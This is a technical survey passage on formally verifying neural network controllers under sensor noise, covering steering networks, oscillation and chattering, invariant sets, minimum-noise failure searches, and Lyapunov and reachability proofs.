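Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) ran two checks on the output's sign in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained two networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, to steer a simulated car from greyscale images of 80 by 64 pixels. Negative outputs steer left and positive outputs steer right.

A box around an image has 5,120 dimensions, and most of the points in it are images with random speckles that no camera would produce. Parameshwaran and Wang instead trained a second network to compress each image into 8 numbers and then turn those numbers back into an image with a decoder. They attached the decoder to the steering network and used α,β-CROWN to check the combination over a region of the 8 numbers. They built this region around the values for a sample of images that call for similar steering.

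They checked two conditions on the sign and three on the size of the output:

- In the region for left turns, the output is never above zero.
- In the region for right turns, the output is never below zero.
- In the regions for steering values from −0.4 to −0.1, from −0.1 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.4, the output stays within the same limits.

The sign conditions allow an output of exactly zero, so they are slightly weaker than a strict sign check. Both networks met all five conditions on unaltered images, and each proof took less than a second.

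Parameshwaran and Wang then retrained the compression on images with altered brightness or added motion blur, and repeated the checks:

| Change to the images | Network | Conditions on the sign | Conditions on the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 80–120% | NvidiaNet | both proved | 0.1 to 0.4 not met |
| Brightness 80–120% | ResNet18 | both proved | all proved |
| Brightness 60–140% | NvidiaNet | both proved | 0.1 to 0.4 not met |
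| Brightness 60–140% | ResNet18 | both proved | all proved |
| Brightness 50–150% | ResNet18 | right turns not met | 0.1 to 0.4 not met |
| Blur over 1–2 pixels | both | both proved | all proved |
| Blur over 3–4 pixels | NvidiaNet | both proved | 0.1 to 0.4 not met |
| Blur over 3–4 pixels | ResNet18 | both proved | all proved |
| Blur over 5–6 pixels | ResNet18 | both proved | all proved |

The direction of steering was more robust than its strength. In all three cases where NvidiaNet missed a condition, that condition was the limit on strong right turns, and the checks still proved that the car would not steer left. According to the study's text, NvidiaNet failed at both levels of blur and ResNet18 failed at the strongest, but the results table lists a blur failure only for NvidiaNet at 3–4 pixels.

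For comparison, Parameshwaran and Wang checked the two sign conditions directly on the pixels, using the images with altered brightness. Both networks passed again, but the proofs took 3.2 to 5 seconds, roughly ten times as long as with the compressed input. Parameshwaran and Wang do not state the range they allowed for each pixel, so it is unclear how much noise these proofs cover.

The faster method's proofs cover only images that the decoder can produce. Real images differ from their reconstructions, and Parameshwaran and Wang assume that this changes the steering output only slightly. They aim for a difference of about 1% of the output, but measuring the difference on a set of images does not prove a limit for all others. Even a small difference could reverse the output's sign when the car is steering almost straight ahead, because the output is then close to zero.

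The only sign check that failed was for ResNet18 at 50–150% brightness, and this failure does not prove that the sign flips. Parameshwaran and Wang count a condition as unmet whenever the program cannot prove it, including when the bounds are too loose. They report neither a running time nor a counterexample for this check. A decoded image in the region for right turns that makes ResNet18 steer left would prove that the sign flips.

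## When does a flipped sign make the system oscillate?

A reversed command moves the plant the wrong way, and the effect may die out within a step or keep the plant oscillating. No controller that commands both directions can avoid flips altogether, so it is more practical to ask how much harm they do.

### Why some flips are unavoidable

Let f be a continuous controller whose output is positive at one input and negative at another. Suppose also that the region of possible inputs is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces. Then:

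1. A continuous function maps a connected region onto an interval. This interval contains a positive and a negative number, so it also contains zero, and some input z has f(z) = 0.
2. If an input x₀ is within δ of z in every entry, the perturbation box around x₀ contains z.
3. A zero output counts as a flip, so the sign is not δ-locally robust at x₀.

The argument applies to all ReLU and hyperbolic tangent networks because they are continuous. The conclusion also holds if the output jumps from negative to positive without passing through zero, because any box that crosses the edge between the two regions contains inputs that produce each sign.

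The inputs with a fragile sign therefore form a band that extends δ to either side of the switching surface. Retraining can only move this band. Many controllers spend most of their time inside it because their target lies on the switching surface. A cart with a well-balanced pole needs almost no push, and Aurora needs almost no change once its sending rate is right. A flip does little harm there if the command is weak. An engineer needs to know whether the switching surface also runs through inputs where the command's direction matters.

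### A fixed step and a proportional command

A plant with a single number as its state shows how much depends on the strength of the command. The target is 0, and each command is added to the state: x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t. The controller receives the reading y_t = x_t + e_t, where the error e_t is at most δ in size. Compare two controllers:

- **Fixed step:** u_t = −s if y_t > 0, and u_t = s otherwise.
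- **Proportional:** u_t = −k·y_t, with a gain k between 0 and 1.

The fixed-step controller can never rest, because it has no command for staying put. Its error has the following limit:

1. If |x| > δ, the reading has the correct sign, and the state moves a distance s towards the target. From beyond δ + s, it gets closer by s at every step until it is within δ + s.
2. If |x| ≤ δ, the sign may be wrong. The next state is then at most δ + s from the target.
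3. A correct step from between δ and δ + s ends no further than δ from the target on the same side, or less than s from it on the other side.

The state therefore ends up within δ + s of the target and stays there. It can reach this limit because, at x = δ, an error of −δ gives a reading of 0, and the controller moves the state up to δ + s.

For the proportional controller, substituting the command gives x_{t+1} = (1 − k)x_t − k·e_t, so |x_{t+1}| ≤ (1 − k)|x_t| + kδ. Subtracting δ from both sides gives

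|x_{t+1}| − δ ≤ (1 − k)(|x_t| − δ).

Any excess over δ shrinks by the factor 1 − k at each step, so in the long run the state is at most δ away from 0. A constant sensor error of −δ produces this worst case, because the state settles at δ, where the controller reads 0 and does nothing.

The following run uses δ = 0.5, s = 1 and k = 0.5, with the same reading errors for both controllers. An asterisk marks a command in the wrong direction.

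| Step | Reading error | State (fixed step) | Command | State (proportional) | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2.40 | −1 | 2.40 | −1.30 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 1.40 | −1 | 1.10 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.40 | +1* | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.40 | −1 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.40 | +1* | 0.25 | +0.13* |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.40 | −1 | 0.38 | −0.39 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.09* |
| 7 | 0.3 | −0.60 | +1 | −0.11 | −0.10* |
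| 8 | | 0.40 | | −0.20 | |

The proportional controller has three flips and the fixed-step controller has two, but the proportional controller stays within 0.5 of the target from step 4 onwards, while each flip of the fixed-step controller moves the state back out to 1.4. The proportional controller's flips have less effect because the sign is wrong only when the reading error is larger than the state. The reading is then at most δ − |x| in size, so the wrong command moves the state by at most k(δ − |x|), which cannot take it past δ.

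### Aurora's sending rate

Aurora's output also has a size, but the sender applies it as a percentage change. Suppose that the output alternates between a and −a, starting from a rate r:

- After the output a, the rate is r(1 + αa).
- After the output −a, the rate is r(1 + αa) ÷ (1 + αa) = r.

After equal and opposite outputs, the rate returns exactly to its starting value, so it oscillates with no net change. With Jay and colleagues' value of α = 0.025, outputs of 1 and −1 move the rate between 20 and 20.5 Mbps, and outputs of 4 and −4 move it between 20 and 22 Mbps. If negative outputs multiplied the rate by 1 − αa instead of dividing it by 1 + αa, each pair of 4 and −4 would also lower the rate by 1%.

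The main harm from flipped signs is lost progress. If capacity rises to 30 Mbps, a sender at 20 Mbps needs 17 outputs of 1 to use it all. The rate depends only on the number of increases minus the number of decreases, so their order doesn't matter. If noise independently flips each output with probability one quarter, the sender gains only half a step per interval on average and needs about 34 intervals. If the probability is one half, the sender makes no progress on average.

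A small α limits the swings but also makes the sender slower to change its rate. With α = 0.25, the same outputs of 1 and −1 would make the rate alternate between 20 and 25 Mbps, but doubling the rate would take 4 intervals instead of about 28. With the original α and outputs of 0.25 and −0.25, the thresholds in Zangooei and colleagues' check, the rate would alternate between 20 and 20.125 Mbps, a barely noticeable change. Still, *Canopy* (2024) reports that established neural congestion controllers are not robust to noisy network measurements and that some of their decisions can lead to very poor performance.

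### How delay adds to the swing

With delayed readings, the controller keeps pushing after the state has passed the target. If the fixed-step controller acts on readings that are d steps old, its error limit rises from δ + s to δ + (d + 1)s. The state moves by at most s per step, so if it is above this limit, then d + 1 steps earlier it was already above δ. The controller based its latest command on that earlier state, read the sign correctly and stepped down, so an upward step can never carry the state across the limit. With δ = 0.5 and s = 1, a delay of two steps raises the largest error from 1.5 to 3.5.

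Delay can make a proportional controller oscillate even when its readings are exact. With k = 1 and no delay, the controller reaches the target in one step. If the readings are one step old, the rule becomes x_{t+1} = x_t − x_{t−1}. Starting from 1 and 1, the state runs through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats. Above k = 1, the swings grow. Aurora has this kind of delay, because Jay and colleagues define its input as a history that ends a small number of intervals before the current one.

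For controllers that use only the sign, Tong, Grussler and Chong (2025), in *Self-sustained oscillations in discrete-time relay feedback systems*, derived limits on how long such an oscillation takes to repeat. They assume exact readings and a stable linear plant whose response to a brief push is positive and fades at every step. They study oscillations with one peak per period and prove that:

- if the plant starts to respond within the same time step, no such oscillation can sustain itself;
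- if the response starts P steps late, an oscillation with a period of at least P steps must have a period between 2P and 2(P + Q), where Q is the number of steps by which more than half of the total response has arrived;
- if P is above 1 and the response also fades ever more slowly, the period is at most 4P + 2.

With a delay of three steps and such a fading response, the period is therefore between 6 and 14 steps. The same system can have more than one possible oscillation. If the plant retains a tenth of its response from one step to the next, a delay of three steps allows periods of both 6 and 2 steps, and the starting state determines which one occurs. *Unimodal self-oscillations and their sign-symmetry for discrete-time relay feedback systems* (Tong, Grussler and Chong, 2026) extended the theory to controllers with a dead zone, a range of small readings that produce no command.

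Given these limits, a regular oscillation with a period of two to four times the delay suggests that the delay is the cause, because independent random noise has no preferred period. The theorems don't cover the one-dimensional plant above, because the effect of a push on it never fades. But with exact readings, the fixed-step controller still settles into an oscillation with a period of two steps, twice the one-step delay before a command shows up in the readings.

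### Steep outputs and high gain

The more steeply a controller's output changes with its sensor readings, the stronger a wrong command can be. Let L be the controller's Lipschitz constant. If an error of at most δ reverses the sign, the output is zero somewhere between the true and measured readings. That point is within δ of the measured readings, so the wrong output has a size of at most Lδ. For example, if an error of 0.01 changes the output from just above zero to −0.25, L must be at least 25. A controller that outputs only the sign, at full strength, has no finite L, so an arbitrarily small error can cause a full-strength wrong command.

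High gain also makes the state overshoot. If k is between 1 and 2, the proportional controller's command carries the state past the target even when the reading is exact. The largest long-run error is then kδ/(2 − k), which errors of alternating sign can approach:

| Gain k | Largest long-run error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | δ |
| 1 | δ |
| 1.5 | 3δ |
| 1.9 | 19δ |
| 2 or more | no limit |

At k = 2, a state of 1 becomes −1 and then 1 again, even without noise. When k is above 2, each swing is larger than the last. A designer who raises the gain to correct errors faster may therefore turn harmless flips into large oscillations.

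Fast parts of the plant that the designer left out of the model can have a similar effect. *Chattering analysis of Lipschitz continuous sliding-mode controllers* (2020) studies controllers that push the state onto a chosen surface and hold it there. It explains that very high gain can excite the unmodeled fast parts and cause rapid oscillation near the surface, even if the command is continuous. A neural network can be continuous but very steep, so continuity alone does not rule out this oscillation.

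### What chattering does to actuators

Chattering is the rapid repeated reversal of a command. An ideal sliding-mode controller would switch infinitely fast, so its opposing pushes would cancel out. In practice, slow actuators and sensors, time delays, hysteresis and digital sampling prevent this (*The Bode Plots for Sliding-Mode Control Design*, 2025). The actuator, the motor or valve that carries out the command, is often the largest source of delay.

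The actuator also takes most of the damage. If a controller issues 50 commands per second and reverses direction each time, the actuator has to reverse 180,000 times per hour. A valve built for a million reversals would wear out in less than six hours. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) states that rapid oscillation in learned controllers can greatly shorten the life of components. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also lists higher energy consumption and less reliable control as effects.

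Some actuators cannot follow rapid reversals, so they smooth out the command. This protects the plant from the swings but adds a delay to the loop. Simulated actuators often respond perfectly, so a controller can chatter and still score well in simulation. When Ahn and colleagues trained a robot arm to move its tip to a target, an ordinary training method produced strongly oscillating commands. The tip came within 5 cm of the target in 88.5% of simulated attempts, but in only 2.8% of attempts on the real arm. Other differences between the simulator and the arm may have contributed to this drop.

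Aurora's reversals leave capacity unused when the sending rate is too low and add to queues when it is too high. They cause no mechanical wear, because Aurora has no moving parts.

### Choosing a side of an obstacle

Flips are most dangerous when either direction is acceptable but switching between them is not. De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, trained a controller for a simulated vehicle that moves forward at constant speed and has to pass an obstacle on its way to a target straight ahead. The controller learned to steer left when the vehicle was left of the centre line and right when it was right of it, and both routes are equally good. With noise of size 0.1 in the measured sideways position, the vehicle passed the obstacle when it started 0.15 to either side of the centre line, but crashed into it when it started on the line. These are individual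 runs, so they show that a crash can happen but not how likely it is.

A simple calculation shows how noise can keep the vehicle in the middle. Suppose it moves 0.02 sideways between commands and is 0.01 to the left of the centre line:

1. An error of 0.1 makes it appear to be 0.09 to the right, so it steers right and ends up 0.01 to the right.
2. An error of 0.1 the other way makes it appear to be 0.09 to the left, so it steers left and returns to its starting side.

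If this continues, the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle. Any noise above 0.01, half the distance the vehicle moves sideways between commands, can cause the same pattern. More frequent commands lower this threshold, and it falls to zero for a controller that responds continuously. Random errors rarely alternate this regularly, and the vehicle will usually drift to one side eventually, but it may do so too late to avoid the obstacle.

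*Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (Murillo-González and Poveda, 2022) states the general result for vehicles that follow a smooth rule based on their estimated position. Such a vehicle passes the obstacle on one side from some starting points and on the other side from others. For any limit on the position error, however small, some sequence of errors within that limit keeps the vehicle close to the dividing line between these two sets of starting points, at least until it leaves a chosen area around its own starting point. The margin of robustness against worst-case errors is therefore zero. This matters for vehicles that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images, because such estimates are never exact.

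Better training cannot remove the problem from a continuous controller, as another example from de Priester and colleagues shows. A point has to move around a circle to a target, and the sign of the command decides whether it goes clockwise or anticlockwise. The output changes sign at the target and must change back elsewhere on the circle, so a continuous output is also zero at a second point. In the trained controller, this second zero was opposite the target. With noise of 0.1, a run that started there was still stuck nearby after four seconds, while runs that started further to either side reached the target.

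Noise can also help a system escape from such a point. Elamvazhuthi (2026), in *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*, notes that no smooth controller can steer a system to its target from every starting point in a bounded space with obstacles. He adds random noise to the command itself, with a strength that grows with the square of the distance to the target, and proves that the system then reaches the target from every start with probability 1. This is consistent with the result about zero margins, because the designer chooses the noise and lets it fade near the target. The model assumes that the system can bounce off obstacles without damage, which is true of few vehicles, and an awkwardly shaped obstacle can still trap the system for a long time.

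Hysteresis can keep a controller from switching back and forth near the dividing line. The controller stores its last choice of side and switches only after its input has moved clearly to the other side.

### Oscillation with exact readings

The system can oscillate even when the sign is robust at every state it visits. If the fixed-step controller with s = 1 starts at 0.5 and receives exact readings, the state alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 forever. At both points, any reading error smaller than 0.5 leaves the sign unchanged, so a check with δ = 0.1 would succeed every time. The controller oscillates because it cannot take a smaller step.

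Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, proved that learned controllers can have such periodic orbits, which are sequences of states that repeat forever. All readings in their simulations are exact. Their method works as follows:

1. A search program looks for starting states that lead to especially poor runs.
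2. Another program adjusts part of such a run until it almost closes into a loop.
3. The loop becomes a set of equations in which each state must equal the simulator's next step from the state before.
4. A calculation with intervals, which accounts for all rounding errors, proves that these equations have an exact solution close to the loop.

One controller Cyranka and colleagues examined was a short formula for swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there. In the original simulator, the pendulum settled upright in all 100 test runs. They then changed only the numerical method that calculates the pendulum's motion, and in some runs the pendulum kept swinging. The average score fell from −150 to −703, where 0 is the best possible score. They proved that a periodic orbit exists under the new method.

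Deep neural networks did better, but they can still have periodic orbits. The search found no stable periodic orbit for a deep network controlling the pendulum. However, Cyranka and colleagues proved that periodic orbits exist for a network that swings up and balances a pole on a cart, even in the simulator used for training. That network has hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons. The oscillation is small and the pole stays nearly upright, but the system never comes to rest.

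In many controllers, both kinds of oscillation occur together. Ahn and colleagues separate them with a formula for how fast the command a changes:

da/dt = J·(ds/dt) + J·(dε/dt).

Here s is the true state, ε is the reading error, and J is the slope of the controller's output with respect to its readings. The first term remains even with perfect sensors. The second comes from sensor noise, and a steep controller amplifies both terms. An engineer can separate the two effects in simulation by repeating a run from the same starting state with exact readings. If the system still oscillates, noise is not needed to sustain the oscillation.

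Ahn and colleagues ran this comparison on two simulated walking robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. They measured oscillation with a score for rapid changes in the commands, where lower is smoother. The noise level is the largest error as a fraction of each reading's normal variation:

| Noise level | Hopper: oscillation | Hopper: reward | Walker: oscillation | Walker: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
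| 0 | 1.51 | 2,656 | 1.68 | 3,510 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 2,624 | 2.00 | 3,706 |
| 0.2 | 2.48 | 2,176 | 2.23 | 3,301 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1,114 | 2.31 | 1,652 |

At a noise level of 0.1, the hopper's commands oscillate almost 50% more than without noise, but its reward barely changes. Measuring only the reward would miss this extra strain on the motors. Both robots have high oscillation scores even without noise. Walking requires some variation in the commands, but a version of the hopper trained for smoother commands scored only 0.26 without losing reward. Most of the hopper's oscillation without noise was therefore avoidable, but more accurate sensors would not have removed it.

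## Do checks of single inputs add up to a guarantee for the whole run?

A closed loop passes through a sequence of states, and a local check covers the readings at only one of them. If the plant receives only the sign of the output, checks at every state of a run add up to a guarantee for that run, but if the plant also responds to the size of the output, the checks generally are not enough, and a proof has to include the plant.

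### When noise leaves the run unchanged

Suppose the plant is deterministic, so the same state and command always lead to the same next state, and that it receives only the sign of the controller's output. Without sensor errors, it passes through the states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. If the sign is δ-robust at the readings for every one of these states, noise of up to δ in each reading leaves the run exactly as it was:

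1. The noisy run starts in the same state, x₀.
2. Suppose it is in state x_t at step t. The controller then receives an input that differs from the exact readings by at most δ in every entry.
3. The sign is the same throughout this box, so the plant receives the same command as it would without noise.
4. The plant is deterministic, so it moves to x_{t+1}, and steps 2 to 4 apply again.

The guarantee holds however the errors vary from step to step, so even an attacker who knows the whole system cannot change the run with errors of up to δ. The proof also works for a controller that reads a history of measurements, because each entry is off by at most δ.

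A 20-second run with 50 commands per second requires 1,000 checks. A run that repeats a cycle of states requires only one check for each state in the cycle. For the fixed-step controller that alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, two checks prove that noise below 0.5 never changes the run, however long it lasts.

The guarantee requires an exact starting state and no outside disturbances, since a disturbance such as a gust of wind can move the plant to a state that nobody checked. The run must also avoid the band of fragile inputs around the switching surface. A controller with a fixed step s ends up alternating between two states, s apart, on either side of the target. Both can be more than δ from the target only if s is larger than 2δ, so a designer who keeps reducing the step size eventually loses the guarantee.

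### When the size of the command matters

A water tank loses 1 litre per step, and the controller's output sets how much water a pump adds, or removes if the output is negative. If x_t is the tank's contents minus the target at step t, then x_{t+1} = x_t + f(y_t) − 1, where f(y_t) is the controller's output for input y_t. Let the controller be f(y) = 1 − 1.9y.

Without noise, a tank that starts at the target stays there, so there is only one input to check. The output at this input is 1, and its sign is robust to any error below 1/1.9, or about 0.53. The system is also stable, because each step shrinks a deviation by 10%. Errors of only 0.1 can nevertheless reverse the pump:

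| Step | Deviation (litres) | Reading error | Reading | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.10 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −0.36 | −0.1 | −0.46 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.61 | −0.17 |

No error flipped the sign at the checked input. The first errors changed only the size of the output, but this moved the tank's level enough to put the reading outside the certified range. If the errors keep alternating, the deviation approaches 1.9 litres. To cover every possible reading, a check would need a box extending 2 litres to either side of the target, which is 20 times the sensor error. The necessary width depends on the plant, so it cannot be determined from the network alone.

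### A set of states that noise cannot make the system leave

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, describe a way to find a wide enough box. They assume a linear plant that starts at zero, with noise of limited size at every step, forever. Their algorithm looks for a limit on the readings and a limit on the commands that satisfy two conditions:

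- **Network:** if the readings are within their limit, the command is within its limit.
- **Plant:** if all commands so far have been within their limit, the next readings are within theirs.

Methods such as CROWN prove the first condition by bounding the network's output. Together, the conditions keep the system within both limits forever, because permitted readings lead to a permitted command, which leads to permitted readings again. In control engineering, an invariant set is a set that the system cannot leave. If the plant model is inexact, a further condition limits the effect of its errors.

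To check the second condition, the algorithm assumes that all past commands pushed the state in the worst direction. Take the plant x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t. A command of 1 adds 1 to the next state, 0.5 to the one after, then 0.25 and so on. These contributions sum to 2, so commands of at most ū can move the state at most 2ū from zero. With a sensor error of 0.1, readings can reach 2ū + 0.1.

Suppose output bounds show that the command is never larger than a fifth of the limit on the readings. The algorithm starts with a limit of zero and enlarges it until both conditions hold:

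| Trial limit on readings | Largest command | Largest resulting reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.14 | 0.028 | 0.156 |

The values approach 1/6. The algorithm sets each new trial limit slightly above the last result, so the limit eventually exceeds 1/6 and the algorithm stops with a proof. The algorithm stops without a proof if a limit exceeds the user's maximum.

For an unstable plant, such as a pole balanced on a cart, the effects of a push grow over time, so their sum is infinite. In this case, Wang and colleagues split the network's output into a linear part that stabilises the plant and a remainder. They include the linear part in the plant and bound only the remainder.

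The method requires only a bound on the output, so the output may jump. It therefore also covers controllers that choose from a few fixed commands, which have no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Results for a pole on a cart

Wang and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to balance the pole and added noise to its reading of the pole's angle. They had to change the usual reward, because many networks with a perfect score in training became unstable in longer simulations.

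An older method, which uses a Lipschitz constant, could not certify any noise above 0.014°. If the pole may lean by up to 0.7°, the new method certified noise of about 0.074°, 5.3 times as much. The comparison even favoured the older method, because its Lipschitz constant came from samples and may have been too low.

These proofs apply to a linearised model of the cart and pole. Wang and colleagues also learned a model from 100 short simulations of the nonlinear system and got almost the same certificates. But they estimated the learned model's error by resampling the data, so those certificates hold only with high probability.

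One test of how much noise the system tolerates used a sequence of errors designed so that their effects all push the pole the same way at one chosen moment. With noise of 0.07°, this sequence made the pole lean by 0.44° within 50 seconds. In a million steps of random noise of the same size, the pole never leaned by more than 0.073°. The designed errors have a larger effect because they excite the system's resonance, whereas random errors mostly cancel out over time. For noise below 0.014°, the designed errors reached the certified limit, so the certificate could not have been tighter. For larger noise, they did not reach it.

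### The least noise that can cause a failure

An invariant set shows that a certain level of noise is safe, but more noise may be safe as well. Krish and colleagues, in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, compute the smallest noise that can cause a failure from a given start. Their algorithm works for controllers with a finite list of commands, which includes controllers that use only the sign. It builds a tree of possible runs:

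1. For each command on the list, find the smallest reading error that makes the network choose it in the current state. The network's normal choice needs no error.
2. Simulate one step with each command to get the possible next states.
3. Label each new state with the largest error needed anywhere on the path to it.
4. Continue from the unexplored state with the smallest label, and stop at the first failure.

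A verification program finds the errors in step 1 by repeatedly halving an interval. If the controller uses only the sign of the network's output, each state has two successors, one reached without noise and one reached only with an error as large as the robustness radius at that state. The algorithm therefore combines the radii of single inputs into a radius for the whole run.

The first failure the search finds needs the least noise, because the search explores paths with smaller labels first. If the engineer stops the search before it finds a failure, any failure provably needs at least as much noise as the smallest remaining label.

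Suppose the fixed-step controller has s = 1 and starts at 0.5, and the system fails if the state reaches 2.5. An error of 0.5 can flip the first command and move the state to 1.5. Flipping the second command, which would move the state to 2.5, requires an error of 1.5. The least noise that causes a failure is therefore 1.5, three times the robustness radius at the start.

Krish and colleagues tested four simulated systems. They measured noise as a percentage of each variable's range:

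| System | Failure | Commands | Least noise found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft come within 500 feet | 5 | 0.6% |
| Dubins Rejoin, formation flying | Aircraft come within 150 feet | 16 | 7.2% |
| Cart Pole | Pole tips over or cart leaves the track | 2 | 1.6% |
| Lunar Lander | Craft misses the landing pad or drifts too far sideways | 4 | 0.1% |

The claim that the failures found needed less than 1% noise is true only of ACAS Xu and Lunar Lander. For ACAS Xu, 0.6% noise is an error of about 385 feet in distance and 2.3° in each of two angles. An error of about 5° in the bearing of the other aircraft was enough on its own to cause a failure.

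No failure resulted from a single noisy reading. Most failures needed noise in over three quarters of the steps in ACAS Xu and Dubins Rejoin, and in fewer than half in the other two systems. A flip at one input therefore predicts failure poorly in these systems, because the controller usually had time to recover.

For Cart Pole, Krish and colleagues compared their computed minimum of 1.6% noise with the results of three existing methods for attacking learned controllers. The best of these trained a second network to choose the errors, and first succeeded at 1.65%. The other two needed more than 13%.

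The Cart Pole searches covered only 15 steps, so less noise might cause a failure over a longer run. For ACAS Xu, the algorithm worked backwards from collisions until it reached a safe state, so it needed no time limit. In all four systems, the researchers tested only a sample of starting or collision states, so we can't conclude from the table that less noise is safe from every start.

They also replayed the failures from Dubins Rejoin on a version of the controller with continuous commands. The aircraft came close to the 150-foot limit, but no run ended in a collision.

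### Lyapunov proofs with reading errors

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the system approaches the target. Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to prove that V falls, by showing that V(x) minus the value of V at the next state is positive throughout a region. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) sets out how to choose a number c so that every run starting where V is below c stays within the checked region and converges to the target.

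These proofs assume that the controller receives the exact state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a stability proof may no longer hold when the controller has to use an estimate instead.

With noise that never stops, V usually cannot fall all the way to zero. The suitable goal is then input-to-state stability, which *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) defines by the inequality

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far).

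The first term depends on the starting state and fades with time. The second does not fade, but it is small if the disturbance is small. The proportional controller with a gain between 0 and 1 has this property, because V = |x| falls whenever |x| is larger than the sensor error δ.

To prove this for a neural network κ and a plant f, a program has to show that

V(x) − V(f(x, κ(x + e))) > 0

for every state x outside a small region around the target and every error e in the box. The errors are extra inputs to the check, so a system with four state variables and four noisy readings has eight inputs instead of four. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) deals with disturbances that act on the plant instead of the readings, and notes that they complicate verification in a similar way.

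Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, give a related proof for networks that control a linear plant. Disturbances in their model can enter the network's input, so they can represent sensor noise. The proof bounds how much two runs can differ under different disturbances. If one run has no noise and both start in the same state, the root-mean-square difference between them is at most a fixed multiple of the root-mean-square noise.

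This method suits the water tank better than the first proof in this section does, because it allows the run to change slightly. However, it limits only an average over time, so a long run could still include a brief, large deviation. The main calculation depends on the widths of the network's last two layers but not on its depth, which makes the method practical for deep networks.

Finding a suitable V or invariant set is often the hard part. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, train a second network to transform the state space so that a simple box can serve as the invariant set. α,β-CROWN then proves that no step leaves the box. Their method succeeded for all 45 of their test systems, while an adapted older method succeeded for none. Their controllers receive the exact state, so the proofs do not cover sensor noise.

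### Reachability proofs with reading errors

Reachability analysis calculates which states a system can get to. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, work backwards from failure. They look for every starting state from which some sequence of reading errors could lead to a failure within a set time. For a neural network controller, the method has three steps:

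1. Divide the state space into a grid.
2. At each grid point, use α,β-CROWN to bound the command over the box of possible readings.
3. Assume that the worst command within these bounds occurs at every moment, and calculate backwards from the failure states.

Step 2 is the same kind of calculation as a local robustness check, but it keeps the whole range of commands instead of only testing whether the sign is fixed. The method can therefore allow a sign flip if the plant can tolerate it.

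Lin and colleagues applied the method to a simulated lunar rover that estimates its position from camera images. With the headlights off, the possible error in each position coordinate grows by 0.1 metres per second. The grid had 100 values for each of the three state variables and for time, or 100 million points. Bounding the commands took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and the backward calculation took 20 seconds. For the handwritten controller that the network imitates, they also simulated 10,000 runs from each grid state, with random errors. These simulations missed many of the unsafe starting states that the method found.

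On a simpler version of the problem, they compared their method with NNV 2.0, an established program that tracks sets of states through the network and the plant. The set of starting states for which NNV 2.0 could not rule out failure was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as with the new method, because NNV 2.0's errors accumulate over time. NNV 2.0 took about 15 minutes and the new method took 27 seconds, although NNV 2.0 ran on ordinary processors.

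In another test, a neural network estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from camera images, and a short formula uses the estimates to steer. Lin and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68% of those observed on test images. With slightly wider bounds, covering 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe, but other settings of the formula still worked. A setting that reacted too strongly to sideways position steered the aircraft off the runway when the position estimate was wrong. The proof does not cover the rare errors outside the bounds, and images from real operation may produce more of them.

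*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) does part of the check while the system is running. At each step, CROWN calculates a box that contains the true state, given a limit on how much someone may have altered the sensor data. If the intended command could lead out of the safe set from any state in this box, the program replaces it. The paper proves that the system then never leaves the safe set, under certain assumptions. One is that, near the edge of the safe set, the same direction of command is safe for every state in the box. This assumption resembles sign robustness, but it concerns the direction that keeps the plant safe instead of the one the network chooses.

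In a similar runway simulation, altered images caused the unprotected aircraft to leave the runway, while the protected one stayed on it. Each check took about 0.03 seconds, and the controller issued a command every 0.1 seconds.

### What these proofs need

A local check needs only the network, one input and δ. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which verifies networks together with the systems they control, also has to specify the starting states, the plant's equations, the possible disturbances, the length of the run and the states to avoid. The requirements differ between methods:

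| Method | Knowledge of the plant | Starting states covered | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local check | None | None | One box |
| Unchanged run | One exact run without noise | One | One check per step |
| Invariant set of Wang, Weng and Daniel | Linear model and a limit on its error | Zero, can be extended | Repeated output bounds |
| Least-noise search | Simulator | One per search | Several checks per explored state |
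| Lyapunov proof with reading errors | Equations | A whole region | Bounds over all states and errors |
| Backward reachability | Equations | All safe states on the grid | Bounds at every grid point |

A plant model can be hard to obtain. For Aurora, it would have to describe the queue on the link and the behaviour of other senders. The grid in a reachability proof also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 values per variable, going from four variables to six increases the grid from 100 million points to a trillion.

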